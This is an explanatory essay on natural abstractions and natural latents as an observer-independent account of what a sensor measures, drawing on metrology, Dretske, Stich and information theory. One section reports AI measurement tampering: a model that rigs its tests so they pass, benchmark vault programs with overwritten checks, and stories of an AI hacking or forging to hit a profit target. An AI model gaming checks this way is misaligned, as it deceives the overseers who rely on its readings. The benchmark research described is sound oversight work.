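# Natural abstractions as an observer-independent anchor for what a measurement is of

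## What a measurement is of, and why purpose usually decides

A measuring instrument outputs a value, called a reading, which people take to be *of* something, such as a temperature, a pressure or an amount of fuel. That something is the measured quantity. A reading always depends on more than one feature of the world, and people ordinarily decide which feature is the measured quantity by considering what the instrument is for. The natural abstraction hypothesis, a conjecture about how minds come to summarise the physical world, suggests instead that the structure of the world determines the measured quantity, independently of anyone's purpose.

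A thermometer on a living room wall, a glass tube with a bulb of coloured alcohol, shows 21 °C. The height of the column depends most directly on the temperature of the alcohol in the bulb. The bulb exchanges heat with the thin layer of air beside it, and that air mixes slowly with the rest of the air in the room. Sunlight through a window can warm the bulb while hardly warming the air. A bubble in the column or a scale that has slipped also shifts every reading. Which of these does the thermometer measure?

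Almost everyone would say that a thermometer hung in a room measures the temperature of the room's air, because somebody hung it there to find out how warm the room was. A gardener might fix the same kind of thermometer to a south-facing wall to learn how hot things get in the sun. The effect of sunlight is part of the gardener's result but an error for the householder, even though the two thermometers are physically identical.

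### The quantity intended

Metrologists, the scientists who study measurement, have written this answer into their definition of the measurand, their term for the quantity being measured. Their reference work is the International Vocabulary of Metrology, which eight international organisations maintain through the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM). In its third edition, from 2008, JCGM's *2.3 measurand* defines the term as "quantity intended to be measured". The second edition's definition, "particular quantity subject to measurement", did not mention intent. A 2014 annotation explains that the definition changed because the quantity an instrument actually measures may differ from the one its user intended to measure. Once the two have separate names, a metrologist can often calculate the intended quantity from the measured one.

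The entry's two examples show how this works. In the first, a voltmeter draws a little current from the battery it tests, which lowers the voltage between the terminals. If the battery has internal resistance r and the voltmeter has resistance R, the meter shows V = E × R/(R + r), where E is the battery's voltage with nothing connected. Someone who wants E can solve for it. In the second, a steel rod's length is specified at 20 °C, but the workshop is at 23 °C. Steel expands by a little over ten millionths of its length per degree, so a one-metre rod measures about 0.035 mm too long, and the machinist subtracts the difference. The rod also has a length at 23 °C, so the measurement is "too long" only because someone specified 20 °C.

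A draft of the fourth edition, JCGM (2023), keeps the reference to intent and explains in more detail that "measurand" used to cover both the intended quantity and the quantity with which the measuring system interacts. The drafters wanted the word to mean only the intended quantity. The draft also notes that a rod whose surfaces are irregular below the scale of a millimetre has no single length in micrometres. One could define its length as an average distance between opposite points or as the distance between two chosen points, and the rod's physical state only partly constrains that choice. Some measurands in laboratory medicine depend entirely on an agreed procedure. For example, laboratories can compare results for the activity of a certain liver enzyme in blood plasma only if they followed the same steps.

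Usage varies. IUPAC's *measurand* (2025), an entry in its compendium of chemical terminology, still has the older wording, which does not mention intent and comes from recommendations of 1996. The fourth edition of the vocabulary has been through a long revision, and the committee decided at JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026) to put it to a vote. The draft text of ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* gives the ballot dates as 21 April to 14 July 2026.

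There is a strong case for letting the user's intent decide what a measurement is of. A reading depends on several things, and physics does not rank them. A reading can be wrong only relative to a target, as the rod shows, and the user's intention is the obvious place to find one. A single mechanism can also measure two quantities. An aircraft's altimeter, as Embry-Riddle's *Altitude Definitions & Measurement* explains, is a pressure gauge with a scale based on a standard model of the atmosphere. It converts the local air pressure into the height at which the model has that pressure. When the real atmosphere departs from the model, the reading corresponds to the correct pressure but the wrong height. Whether that counts as an error depends on which of the two the pilot wanted to know.

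Intent alone can't determine what an instrument measures. A wall thermometer can't measure the price of butter, whatever its user intends, because its reading doesn't depend on that price. Whether a reading depends on a quantity is a physical fact. On the usual account, the candidates are the quantities the reading physically depends on, and the measured quantity is chosen from among them according to purpose. A purpose-free account, which fixes the measured quantity without reference to what any designer or user wants, can keep the physical requirement and needs only a different way to choose among the candidates.

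Defining the measured quantity as whatever the instrument interacts with, as the older wording might suggest, takes us only as far as the point of contact. On this definition, a wall thermometer measures the temperature of its own bulb, or of the few millimetres of air around it, depending on where we take the instrument to end. If a child holds a lit match under the bulb, the thermometer shows the bulb's temperature correctly, so on this definition nothing has gone wrong. A useful purpose-free account has to identify something further out in the room as what is measured, and justify stopping there.

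### Indicating many things, representing one

The American philosopher Fred Dretske described the same structure in more general terms. A state of a device *indicates* a condition if the state would not have occurred without the condition. This reliable dependence is a form of what philosophers call natural meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of smoke in an unspoiled forest, which means fire whether or not anyone sees it.

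Representation takes more than indication. *Aspects of Cognitive Representation* (Dretske, 1984) defines a representational system as any system "whose function it is to indicate" how things stand with some other object, condition or magnitude. A car's tachometer represents the speed of the crankshaft by indicating how fast the engine is turning. In Dretske's doorbell example, the ringing indicates that someone is pressing the button, and therefore that someone is at the door. We could add that it also indicates that current is flowing in the wire and that the household has paid its electricity bill. Dretske holds that the bell represents only one of these things, the position of the button.

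Adding function to indication makes it possible for a reading to be wrong. Indication alone cannot be false. If animals in some neighbourhood regularly press the doorbells, a ring there does not indicate a visitor. The lecture notes of MIT OpenCourseWare (2015) quote Dretske's example of a pressure gauge on a tank. If a certain needle position is the gauge's response to 10 psi when it is working properly, then a gauge with its needle in that position represents the tank as being at 10 psi. If the needle has stuck there and the tank is really at 5 psi, the gauge is in error, because what it represents depends on how it responds when working properly.

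An engineer who took apart an unlabelled fuel gauge would find several things it could be a gauge of. The needle depends on the current in a wire, the current on the position of a float, and the float on the level of the fuel, which varies with the fuel's volume and weight. In the 1984 paper, Dretske saw little to dispute in such simple cases. He wrote that a fuel gauge's physical construction and the laws that govern it clearly reveal what it indicates, which suggests that we could identify what it measures without appealing to its purpose. But he acknowledged in his later book *Explaining Behavior* that indicators indicate more than one thing. Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, a commentary on the book, quotes him as saying that they "normally indicate a great many things", and explains that an indicator's function narrows these down to one. In a thermostat, whose metal strip bends with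 the temperature, the designer settles what the strip has the function of indicating.

Dretske held that learning can give an animal's internal states their functions without a designer. Stich was doubtful, and his main example is a rat in a laboratory box. When the experimenter closes a switch, a light comes on and a second switch closes, connecting a bar to a food dispenser. The rat learns to press the bar when it sees the light, so some state of its brain must now indicate that the light is on. The same state also indicates that the first switch is closed, that the second is closed, that the experimenter is in the laboratory, that the city's power grid is working, that pressing the bar will bring a piece of Rat Chow, and that it will bring food. Stich was willing to rule out the power grid, but he could find no way to decide whether the state's function is to indicate the light, the Rat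 Chow or the food. He thought the intuitive notion of function had too little content to settle the question.

His target was a theory of belief, but the same difficulty arises for any device that has no designer to consult. The purpose-free account will also have to deal with the same list, and will have to do so without appealing to purpose.

### When a system is rewarded for readings

For most of the history of instruments, this question had little practical importance, because thermometers are not rewarded for showing 21 °C. It matters in artificial intelligence because developers often train systems by reinforcement learning, in which the system receives a numerical reward and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned it. When developers cannot observe the outcome directly, they base the reward on readings that stand in for it. A system can then raise its reward by changing the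 world, as when someone turns up the heating, or by changing only the reading, as the child does with the match.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) defines measurement tampering as an AI system manipulating several measurements "to create the illusion of good results instead of achieving the desired outcome". Its standard example is a programming model that is rewarded for passing automatic tests. Instead of writing code that works, the model interferes with the tests so that they pass.

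That definition depends heavily on the word "desired", as one of the researchers' datasets shows. The dataset consists of short Python programs about a vault, represented by a list that at first contains a "Diamond" object. A protector and a robber each carry out some actions, and then three checks run: the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". The researchers stipulate that the true outcome is whether a Diamond object is still in the list. In one program, the robber takes the diamond and a rock of equal hardness stays behind. The protector has overwritten the shine check so that it always returns 5, and the printed description so that it always mentions a diamond. All three checks come out positive even though the diamond is gone.

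In this program, the shine check no longer depends on what is in the vault, but the hardness check still does. It correctly gives the hardness of the hardest object present, and it misleads only someone who wanted to know about a diamond. Roger and colleagues count both as tampering because both separate the readings from the outcome they had chosen, though a purpose-free definition might well treat them differently. Another of their datasets contains stories about an AI with a profit target, and in some of them the AI resorts to hacking or forgery. By the same standard, such a story does not count as tampering if the money really is in the account, however alarming the AI's conduct.

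This is a sensible way to build a benchmark, since the researchers decide what the outcome is and can label every example. It is harder to apply when the intention is less definite. One stand-in that Roger and colleagues mention is the time people spend on a website, as a measure of their satisfaction. A company may never have decided whether it wants satisfied visitors or merely visitors who stay. Intentions can also conflict. A landlord may have put up the thermometer to show that the flat meets a legal minimum, while the tenant reads it to find out whether the corner with the cot is warm enough. Sometimes no one knows the intention, as with an unlabelled instrument from a shipwreck, or there never was one, as with an undesigned signal that arose in a neural network during training.

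A definition without intent would apply in all these cases. It would also help with oversight, because an inspector checking whether a system has tampered with a sensor would not have to rely on the developer's account of what the sensor was for, which the developer could change afterwards. The drawback is that the definition might pick out a quantity nobody cares about. For example, it might imply that the gardener's thermometer in the sun measures air temperature, which is not what the gardener wants to know.

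### The proposal

LessWrong's reference page *Natural Abstraction* quotes the researcher John Wentworth's statement of the natural abstraction hypothesis. According to the hypothesis, for most physical systems, the information that matters far away from the system takes far fewer numbers to write down than the system itself. Under the hypothesis, these short summaries are the high-level concepts that people use, and a wide variety of minds and learning systems will come to use approximately the same ones. For example, the air in a living room contains roughly 10²⁷ molecules, but its effect on a person or a radiator valve depends almost entirely on its temperature and a handful of other numbers. If the hypothesis is true, a sensor would measure the natural summary that its reading tracks, and we would not need purpose to decide what it measures. A wall thermometer would measure the temperature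 of the room because observers converge on that summary, whatever the householder's reasons for hanging it there. However, the hypothesis remains unproven, and a reading may well track several natural summaries at once, in which case Stich's list would be shorter but would still have more than one entry.

Calling a quantity fixed in this way "observer-independent" could mean only that it doesn't depend on anyone's purpose, or, much more strongly, that it doesn't depend on any choice an observer makes, including choices that have nothing to do with wants. Before anyone can look for a summary of the room, someone has to decide where the room ends, whether it includes the walls, how to divide the air into parts, and how long to watch.

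Another of Stich's examples shows how such a choice can matter even when no purpose is involved. Birds learn to avoid monarch butterflies, which taste foul, but cannot tell them by sight from viceroys, which mimic them. The bird's inner alarm indicates a monarch where no viceroys live, but only that the butterfly is one or the other where both are common. If viceroys thinned out gradually from one end of a state to the other, Stich could see no principled point at which the alarm would begin to indicate monarchs alone. What it indicates depends on how large a habitat one considers, and a biologist could draw that boundary without considering what the bird or anyone else is trying to achieve.

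The proposal needs only the weaker sense to be useful. Two engineers who disagree about what a sensor is for could still agree on how to divide the room, and the definition would then give them the same answer. This leaves open how much the remaining choices can alter that answer.

### Bits, coins and hidden causes

We need a little information theory to make "summary" and "tracks" precise, and an example with two coins can introduce it. Suppose a bag holds one coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time and another that lands tails 90 per cent of the time. Someone draws a coin at random, without showing which, and tosses it twice. The two tosses, X1 and X2, are the observables, the parts into which we divide the system for analysis. The identity of the drawn coin is a latent variable, written Λ. A latent variable is a quantity that no one observes directly but that we include in a model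 to explain how the observables vary together.

The entropy of a variable is the average uncertainty about it, in bits. If its possible values x have probabilities p(x), the formula is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

Before anyone knows the coin, heads and tails are equally likely, so each toss has an entropy of exactly 1 bit. Knowing the coin reduces the uncertainty about a toss to 0.47 bits. This is the conditional entropy H(X1 | Λ), the uncertainty that remains about one variable once another is known.

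Mutual information is the size of the drop:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y).

So a toss and the coin share 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information. This quantity is symmetric, so it measures both how informative the toss is about the coin and how informative the coin is about the toss. The two tosses match when both go the coin's favoured way or both go against it. The probability of a match is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, which gives the tosses 0.32 bits of mutual information. All of that comes from the coin, because once Λ is known, the result of the first toss doesn't help predict the second.

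In the living room, thermometers in different corners correspond to the tosses, and the room's temperature corresponds to the coin. The readings rise and fall together, and the room's temperature explains why. Mutual information also gives "tracks" a preliminary meaning, since we can compare how many bits a reading shares with the room's air, the bulb or the sunlight on the wall. The formal version of the proposal also requires, roughly, that the latent variable account for all the dependence among the observables and that each observable alone be enough to recover it.

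The coin fails the last of these conditions if the observables are single tosses, because one toss leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about which coin it was. If an observer instead divides twenty tosses into two batches of ten, either batch alone leaves only about 0.003 bits, and the coin very nearly passes. The coin and the tosses are the same in both cases, and neither calculation depends on what anyone wants, so the difference comes entirely from how the observer divided the tosses.

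## How natural summaries are defined, and why observers would agree on them

Grouping the coin tosses into batches of ten worked because each batch alone held enough evidence to identify the coin. The current definition of a natural summary requires this kind of repetition. Wentworth arrived at it differently, by asking which information about one part of the world remains useful in a distant part.

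### Information that survives distance

The cat's position and direction matter a great deal to a mouse running from it, but the movements of single hairs in the cat's fur don't, because noise washes out their effects before they reach the mouse in any form it could predict. The example comes from *Natural Abstractions*, Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan's 2023 summary and critique of Wentworth's work. As they reconstruct his reasoning, physical interactions are local, so information about the cat has to pass through many intervening layers of the world. Some of it disappears at every layer, and chaos speeds up the loss. Over even a moderate distance, the only information left is what every layer transmits almost perfectly.

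Wentworth's telephone theorem, named after the children's whispering game, makes part of this precise. Suppose players pass a four-digit number down a line, and each player garbles the last digit but hears the others correctly. The line is a Markov chain because what each player hears depends on the earlier players only through the one immediately before. Let X0 be the original number and Xn be what the nth player hears. The mutual information between X0 and Xn can't rise along the chain or fall below zero, so it levels off. In this example, it levels off at the information in the first three digits.

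The theorem covers which information survives as well as how much. Each link Xn in any such chain has a summary fn(Xn) that keeps everything Xn reveals about X0, and far enough along the chain these summaries converge on a single variable. In Jenner and colleagues' proof, the summary is the probabilities that someone who knew only Xn would assign to the possible values of X0. Once the mutual information has nearly levelled off, an earlier link holds almost no information about X0 that a later link lacks. Someone who knew the later link would therefore hardly change those probabilities on learning the earlier one, so the two links' summaries must be nearly the same.

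The theorem is weaker than the natural abstraction hypothesis. It doesn't constrain the size of the surviving summary. All four digits would survive if the players never misheard, and none would if they garbled everything. The claim that real physical systems fall usefully in between is empirical. The theorem also applies only to chains, but the parts of a room affect one another in all directions. Someone could group the air around a radiator into a chain of shells or a chain of slices, and each chain would have its own limit.

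To avoid relying on particular chains, Wentworth turned to redundant information, which can be recovered from many different parts of a system. Suppose the variables are redrawn one at a time, indefinitely, each at random from its distribution given all the others. Information held in only one variable is lost when that variable is redrawn, so whatever survives must have been held in several. Wentworth argued that the limit of every telephone chain depends only on this surviving information. Jenner and colleagues could only sketch the argument, and they were not sure it could be turned into a proof.

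### Two conditions on a summary

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) do without chains. They start from a system already divided into observables X1, X2, …, Xn and impose two conditions on a latent variable Λ.

The first is mediation: given Λ, the observables are independent of one another. With two observables, the error in this condition is I(X1; X2 | Λ), the number of bits that they would still share if someone knew Λ. The other condition is redundancy, which requires that each observable alone be enough to recover Λ:

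H(Λ | Xi) ≤ ε for every i.

In the exact case, ε is zero and Λ is a function of each observable separately. A variable that meets both conditions, exactly or approximately, is a natural latent.

For example, imagine two letters that contain the same random ten-bit password, while each also has its own random five-bit serial number. If the letters are the observables, the password is exactly a natural latent, because anyone can read it off either letter, and for someone who already knows it, reading one letter doesn't help predict the other.

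Either condition alone is easy to meet. A complete record of both letters mediates between them, because it leaves nothing to predict. A constant, such as the number 7, is perfectly redundant, because anyone can recover it from either letter. A summary that meets both conditions must contain everything the observables share and nothing that any of them lacks. In many systems no such summary exists. Wentworth and Lorell show that two observables, X1 and X2, have an exact natural latent only if some function of X1 always equals some function of X2, and the observables are independent given that common value. The password is such a value. Two thermometer readings with independent, smoothly varying noise have no such value, however strongly they correlate, so the interesting physical cases are all approximate.

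### Why a mediator determines whatever is redundant

The rest of the theory depends on one theorem, which has a short proof in the exact case. If Λ is any mediator between X1 and X2, and Λ′ is any variable that can be recovered from either of them alone, then Λ determines Λ′. Because Λ is a mediator, X1 and X2 are independent once the value of Λ is fixed, so a guess at Λ′ from X1 is independent of a guess from X2. But both guesses are always right, so they always agree. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies, so Λ′ has only one possible value for each value of Λ.

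When the conditions hold only approximately, the errors add:

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(X1; X2 | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X1) + H(Λ′ | X2).

Once the mediator is known, the remaining uncertainty about the redundant variable is at most the mediation error plus the two redundancy errors. Wentworth and Lorell prove this with diagrams of how the variables depend on each other. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*, a response to their paper, contains a shorter algebraic proof.

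A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant, so the theorem applies to it in both roles, with three consequences.

- **Minimality.** Every mediator determines the natural latent, which makes it the smallest variable that accounts for everything the observables share. Someone could also mediate between the letters with the password and the first serial number together, but any such variable has to include the password.
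- **Maximality.** The natural latent determines every redundant variable, so it is the largest piece of information available from each observable separately. The password's first digit, or whether it contains a repeated digit, can also be read off either letter, but both follow from the password.
- **Uniqueness.** Any two natural latents over the same observables determine each other. They can differ only in how they label the same information, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. In the approximate case, each leaves only a little uncertainty about the other.

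Uniqueness is the most important of the three for a purpose-free account of measurement, because saying that a sensor measures "the" natural summary of a room would be of little use if the room had dozens.

### What Alice can guarantee about Bob

Wentworth and Lorell base their conclusion about agreement between observers on these results. Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of the same environment. They divide it into the same two observables, X1 and X2, and assign the same probabilities to the possible values of X1 and X2. Each uses a latent variable that mediates between the observables, but their latents may be very different. Alice wants to be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he uses, so that someone who fully understood his concept could translate it into hers.

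By the theorem, she can be sure of this if and only if her latent is natural. The "if" direction again follows from minimality, because Bob's latent is a mediator and every mediator determines any natural latent.

The "only if" half holds because Bob can always use the entire first observable, X1, as his latent. X1 is a mediator because, given X1, nothing about it remains uncertain, so X1 and X2 are trivially independent. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's in this case, it must be recoverable from X1 alone. Bob could also use X2, so Alice's latent must be recoverable from X2 alone as well. Together these requirements are the redundancy condition. In the letters example, if Alice's latent were the password together with the first serial number, it would be a function of Bob's latent if he used the whole of the first letter, but not if he used the second.

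This guarantees that translation is possible, but not that Bob thinks in Alice's terms. If Bob memorised the first letter, he would have the password but might not have noticed that it was one. Similarly, someone with a complete record of the molecules in one corner of a room has enough information to calculate the room's temperature, but may never have done so.

Wentworth and Lorell give two informal reasons to expect observers to actually use natural latents. An observer with limited capacity that must predict one part of the world from another will tend to keep only the smallest sufficient summary. An observer that can't rely on any single input will tend to track what many inputs have in common. Both tendencies lead to the same variable, by minimality and maximality. These are plausible arguments rather than theorems, and experiments have to settle whether minds and trained networks converge.

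### A gas and a thousand coin flips

The standard physical example is a gas in a sealed container at thermal equilibrium. The observables are the molecule-level states of chunks of gas some distance apart. Someone who measured any one chunk could estimate the temperature very precisely, so the temperature is approximately redundant. Chaotic collisions scramble everything else, so once the temperature is known, the details of one chunk barely help predict the details of another. Wentworth and Lorell therefore expect the natural latent to be the temperature, or something equivalent to it. They offer the gas as an intuitive example and don't calculate its errors.

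A rough calculation supports the claim about redundancy. A cubic centimetre of room air contains about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ molecules. The average kinetic energy of N molecules determines the temperature to within a fraction of about √(2/(3N)). For this sample, that is roughly 5 hundred-millionths of a degree, so no observer needs to sample the whole room.

The example assumes that only the temperature is uncertain. If the amount of gas in the container were also uncertain, each chunk would reveal the density too, and by maximality the natural latent would have to include both quantities. The theorem would then fix the combined information but not how to divide it into variables, so it could be expressed as temperature and density or as temperature and pressure.

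Wentworth and Lorell give a second example with numbers. Carol has a coin whose bias, the probability of heads, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches are the observables. The bias mediates between them exactly, because the flips are independent given the bias.

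The median is approximately redundant because the two batches have the same median in about 98 per cent of cases and differ only when the coin is close to fair. Someone who saw only the second batch would have, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first. If there is no mediation error and each redundancy condition is allowed an error of 0.058 bits, the theorem implies that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits.

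That figure is only an upper limit. The first batch determines its median exactly, so one of the two redundancy errors is zero and the limit drops to 0.058 bits. Wentworth and Lorell leave this improvement as an exercise. A direct calculation gives about 0.04 bits.

The median is not a natural latent, because it reveals too little. Someone who knows that heads won both times would still learn a lot about the second batch from seeing 900 heads in the first. The exact bias is too detailed, since no number of flips will reveal its hundredth decimal place. We have to round the bias to get close to meeting both conditions. Suppose we record only which tenth of the range from 0 to 1 it falls in. Either batch then leaves about 0.3 bits of uncertainty about the rounded bias, which explains all but about 1 of the 3.9 bits the batches share. Rounding to hundredths would explain more of the dependence,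 but each batch would leave more than 2 bits of uncertainty about the rounded value.

Longer batches allow finer rounding but don't remove this trade-off. The same is true of a gas. If its temperature could lie anywhere in a range of 20 degrees, two one-cubic-centimetre portions share about 26 bits of information, and the best rounding has an error of a bit or two. So the temperature of a gas is "approximately natural" in the sense that the error is small relative to the shared information, even though the error in bits never becomes very small.

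### Summaries that no one can fully recover

Wentworth and Lorell previously used a looser version of redundancy, which the unrounded bias comes closer to meeting. A *stochastic* natural latent still has to mediate between the observables, but neither observable has to reveal the latent's value, as long as someone who has seen one would learn almost nothing more about the latent from seeing the other. They call the stricter kind, with H(Λ | Xi) ≤ ε, *deterministic*.

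Under the looser definition, a latent can contain any amount of irrelevant noise. For example, the password combined with the result of a die roll that nobody saw still qualifies, because neither letter reveals anything about the die and so neither adds to what the other reveals. Stochastic natural latents are therefore not unique, and they support a weaker guarantee. In an earlier paper by Wentworth, also titled *Natural Latents*, Alice could be sure only that her latent was a stochastic function of Bob's, meaning that his latent fixed the probabilities of the values of hers and the observables could add nothing. Wentworth and Lorell write in the introduction to the 2025 *Natural Latents* that they had known the deterministic version was cleaner but had worried that it would fit too few real cases.

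The discussion of Wentworth and Lorell's *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) contains an everyday example of how the two kinds of latent differ. Suppose that a mirror fogs over and your skin comes out in goose pimples at about the same temperature. If you know the temperature, looking at the mirror doesn't help you predict the state of your skin, and if you have already seen the mirror, checking your skin adds almost nothing to what you know about the temperature. The temperature is therefore a stochastic natural latent, but you can't work it out in degrees from either observable. You can work out from either one whether the temperature has passed the threshold, and this yes-or-no fact is the deterministic natural latent. The restriction matters in practice for an account of what sensors measure, because the natural summary of a set of signals can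 be much coarser than the quantity people would name.

The title of that post, in which ∃ means "there exists", states the conjecture that connects the two definitions. If an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one should also exist, with errors larger by at most a fixed factor. Researchers could then look for the stochastic kind, which is easier to test for in data, and know that the more useful deterministic kind also existed. In August 2025 Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof with a factor of about 9. It relied on a lemma from *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, according to which redrawing a latent's value using only one of the observables would increase the redundancy errors by only a bounded factor. In October 2025 Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found that the lemma was wrong, which invalidated the proof. They then tried to prove the conjecture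 in other ways, as Harwood describes in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform*.

In August 2026, Lorell published a new proof in *Redux*, after about a month of work with large language models. It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The theorem covers any two observables with finitely many possible values. For any stochastic latent, there is a deterministic latent whose three errors (one for mediation and two for redundancy) add up to at most 1,771 times the sum of the stochastic latent's corresponding errors.

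People discussing Lorell's post soon reduced the factor to 698 and then to 96, and showed that it can't be lower than 1.948. One of them proved a version for any number of observables, with a factor that depends on their number. A stricter version turned out to be false. It would have required the deterministic latent to mediate at least as well as the stochastic one, while still limiting the growth of its redundancy errors.

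The theorem proves the conjecture in principle, but its bound is too loose to be useful in cases like Carol's coin. The stochastic errors of the bias total about 1 bit, which makes the theorem's limit 96 bits. A constant already meets that limit, because it is always a deterministic latent and its only error is the information the observables share, which is 3.9 bits for the two batches. Rounding to tenths gives a total error of about 1.6 bits, which suggests that the bound is far looser than necessary here. Lorell expects the true factor to be between 2 and 5 and hopes for a constructive proof, which would show how to build the deterministic latent.

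### Splitting shared information into parts

A single natural latent has to be recoverable from every observable, and much of what matters about the world can't be recovered that way. Suppose a third letter contains the same password, and a second password appears in only the first two letters. Then there is no natural latent over the three letters. Any mediator must include the second password, because the first two letters share it, but nobody can recover it from the third.

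Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, allows several latents at once and attaches each to the set of observables it helps explain. In this example, it would attach the first password to all three letters, the second to two of them, and each serial number to its own letter.

*Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains the idea with an information desk. Guests arrive with questions, and clerks look up the answers in notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it bears on, and a clerk must fetch every notebook whose tags match any of a guest's questions. The aim is to arrange the information so that clerks carry as little text as possible, whatever combination of questions a guest brings. In the formal theory, the questions are variables, the notebooks are latents, and entropy stands in for the amount of text. The entropy of a set of variables is a lower limit on the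 average length of any code for them (Harwood, 2026, *Condensation*).

With the original two letters, a guest who wants one letter's contents needs 15 bits, and a guest who wants both needs 20, since the password counts only once. If the desk keeps everything in a single notebook, clerks carry 20 bits even for a guest who asks about one letter. If it keeps a separate notebook for each letter, they carry 30 bits for a guest who asks about both. With one notebook for the password and one for each serial number, they carry exactly 15 bits for one letter and 20 for both. Eisenstat calls an arrangement a perfect condensation if it reaches the minimum for every combination of questions. His *conditioned score* measures the amount carried. It counts only what each latent adds to the more widely shared latents above it, because clerks always fetch those as well.

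*A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) gives a more realistic example. The observables are 36 points on a plane, which always fall into four clusters, and the clusters form two groups. Cluster centres in the same group are fairly close together, and all four clusters have roughly the same shape, either round or stretched along one of the two diagonals.

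One model generates the points in sequence, each depending on all the earlier ones. This is efficient for someone who asks about all 36, but someone who asks only about the last point has to retrieve the whole sequence. If a model instead produces all the points from a single block of random numbers, people have to retrieve more than they need for nearly every question. Gillen and Chiang's third model attaches the shape to all 36 points, each group's centre to the points in that group, each cluster's centre to the points in that cluster, and the remaining noise to individual points. It scores much better for most sets of points. People would also describe the picture in these terms, although the scoring rule doesn't refer to people.

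The score is still not perfect, because a perfect condensation requires each observable to determine by itself every latent attached to it, which is the redundancy condition again. From one point we can roughly estimate the centre of its cluster, but we can't tell whether the cluster is round or stretched.

Eisenstat also proved an agreement theorem for two observers who have each constructed a perfect condensation of the same observables. For any set of those observables, each observer has a bundle consisting of the latent for that set and all the more widely shared latents above it. Each observer's bundle determines the other's. In the clustering example, the bundle for a given cluster contains its own centre, its group's centre and the common shape, and the two observers' bundles would be equivalent. The observers needn't agree on how to divide a bundle between its levels. One might record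 a cluster's position on the plane, and the other its displacement from the centre of the group.

When the scores are imperfect, information can leak from one latent into its neighbours, and the general theorem limits how much uncertainty remains once an observer takes some of those neighbours into account. According to *Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026), the two observers' latents should match one to one if each latent can be recovered from a modest number of the observables attached to it, and different latents are attached to sufficiently different sets of observables. If those sets are too similar, each latent of one observer should still follow from a small set of the other's.

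Eisenstat's example of the looser kind of agreement is a random walk, a path that moves one step up or down at each moment with equal probability. An observer might summarise the path by its position at a time near the middle, then at times near the middle of each half, and so on. Another observer could do the same with slightly different times. No position in one summary would correspond exactly to a position in the other, but a few positions from one would nearly determine each position in the other.

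Eisenstat doesn't claim that these results cover most of the world. His worked example of a nearly perfect condensation involves sums of rolls of biased dice, and he would like less artificial examples. He also sees reasons to doubt that the colours at different points of a visual scene have a condensation of this kind. A tree and one of its branches, for example, overlap in scale, so an observer can't easily separate information about one from information about the other.

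Where natural latents exist, the two theories agree. Gillen and Chiang show that any natural latent can be turned into a condensation with one latent at the top, attached to every observable, and that the uniqueness of natural latents is then a special case of Eisenstat's theorem. They also show that, for any subset of the observables in a good condensation, the latents that bear on more than one observable in that subset together form a *weak* natural latent. A weak natural latent can be recovered from all but one of the observables in the subset, but not necessarily from each one alone.

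In *Condensation and Relevance*, Demski says the two theories both aim to show that people who agree on a few objective observables, such as the readings of scientific instruments, will also share many abstract concepts. In both theories, someone still has to choose those observables.

Condensation separates latents only by the observables they attach to, so it combines latents that attach to the same set. Jenner and colleagues discuss a rotating gear, in which any small patch of metal reveals both the gear's rotational velocity and its temperature. Wentworth's hypothesis treats these as two distinct natural abstractions and excludes arbitrary mixtures of them, such as the velocity plus three times the temperature. But both quantities attach to every patch, so condensation gives a single latent containing both and no reason to prefer velocity and temperature to two of their mixtures.

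## What the definition still leaves to the observer

Before calculating a natural latent, an observer has to decide how to divide the system into observables, how far apart in space and time those observables should be, and what probabilities to assign to them. The observer also has to decide whether "recoverable" means recoverable in principle or recoverable with a real computer. None of these decisions requires saying what a sensor is for, but each can change the result.

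### How to divide the system

Jenner and colleagues describe two particles on a line whose positions are always both positive or both negative. If the two positions are the observables, the system contains redundant information, because either position reveals which side of zero both particles are on. But an observer could describe the same state by the particles' centre of mass and the distance between them, and then there is no redundant information.

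A version with numbers makes the contrast exact. Suppose a fair coin decides whether both particles start 10 cm to the right of the origin or 10 cm to the left. Each then strays from its starting point by its own random amount, which follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 cm. If S is +1 for the right and −1 for the left, the positions are

x1 = 10S + e1 and x2 = 10S + e2.

Given S, the positions are independent, so S mediates exactly. Either position also almost always reveals S, since a particle would have to be ten standard deviations from its mean to cross the origin. S is therefore a natural latent containing 1 bit.

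The centre of mass, 10S + (e1 + e2)/2, still shows which side the particles are on, but S cancels out of the separation, e2 − e1. The sum and difference of two independent bell-curve errors with the same spread are themselves independent, so the centre of mass and the separation share no information. With these observables, the only natural latent is therefore a constant.

Physicists often use both descriptions, and Jenner and colleagues know of no theory that picks out the right one. They add that merging or copying variables also changes what is redundant. Copying matters for sensors. Suppose an observer's only two observables are a thermometer's display and the computer log that records it. If the thermometer is off by a degree, both contain the same error, and the natural latent is the incorrect reading.

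Wentworth replies to the critique with an argument from physics. Interactions are local, and he thinks this gives a strongly preferred way to divide up the universe. He argues that it makes no sense to use variables that blend the states of five patches of space far from one another, and that animals don't sense such blends. How an observer describes any single patch doesn't matter, because relabelling an observable doesn't change its information. On this view, the right observables for two well-separated particles are their positions.

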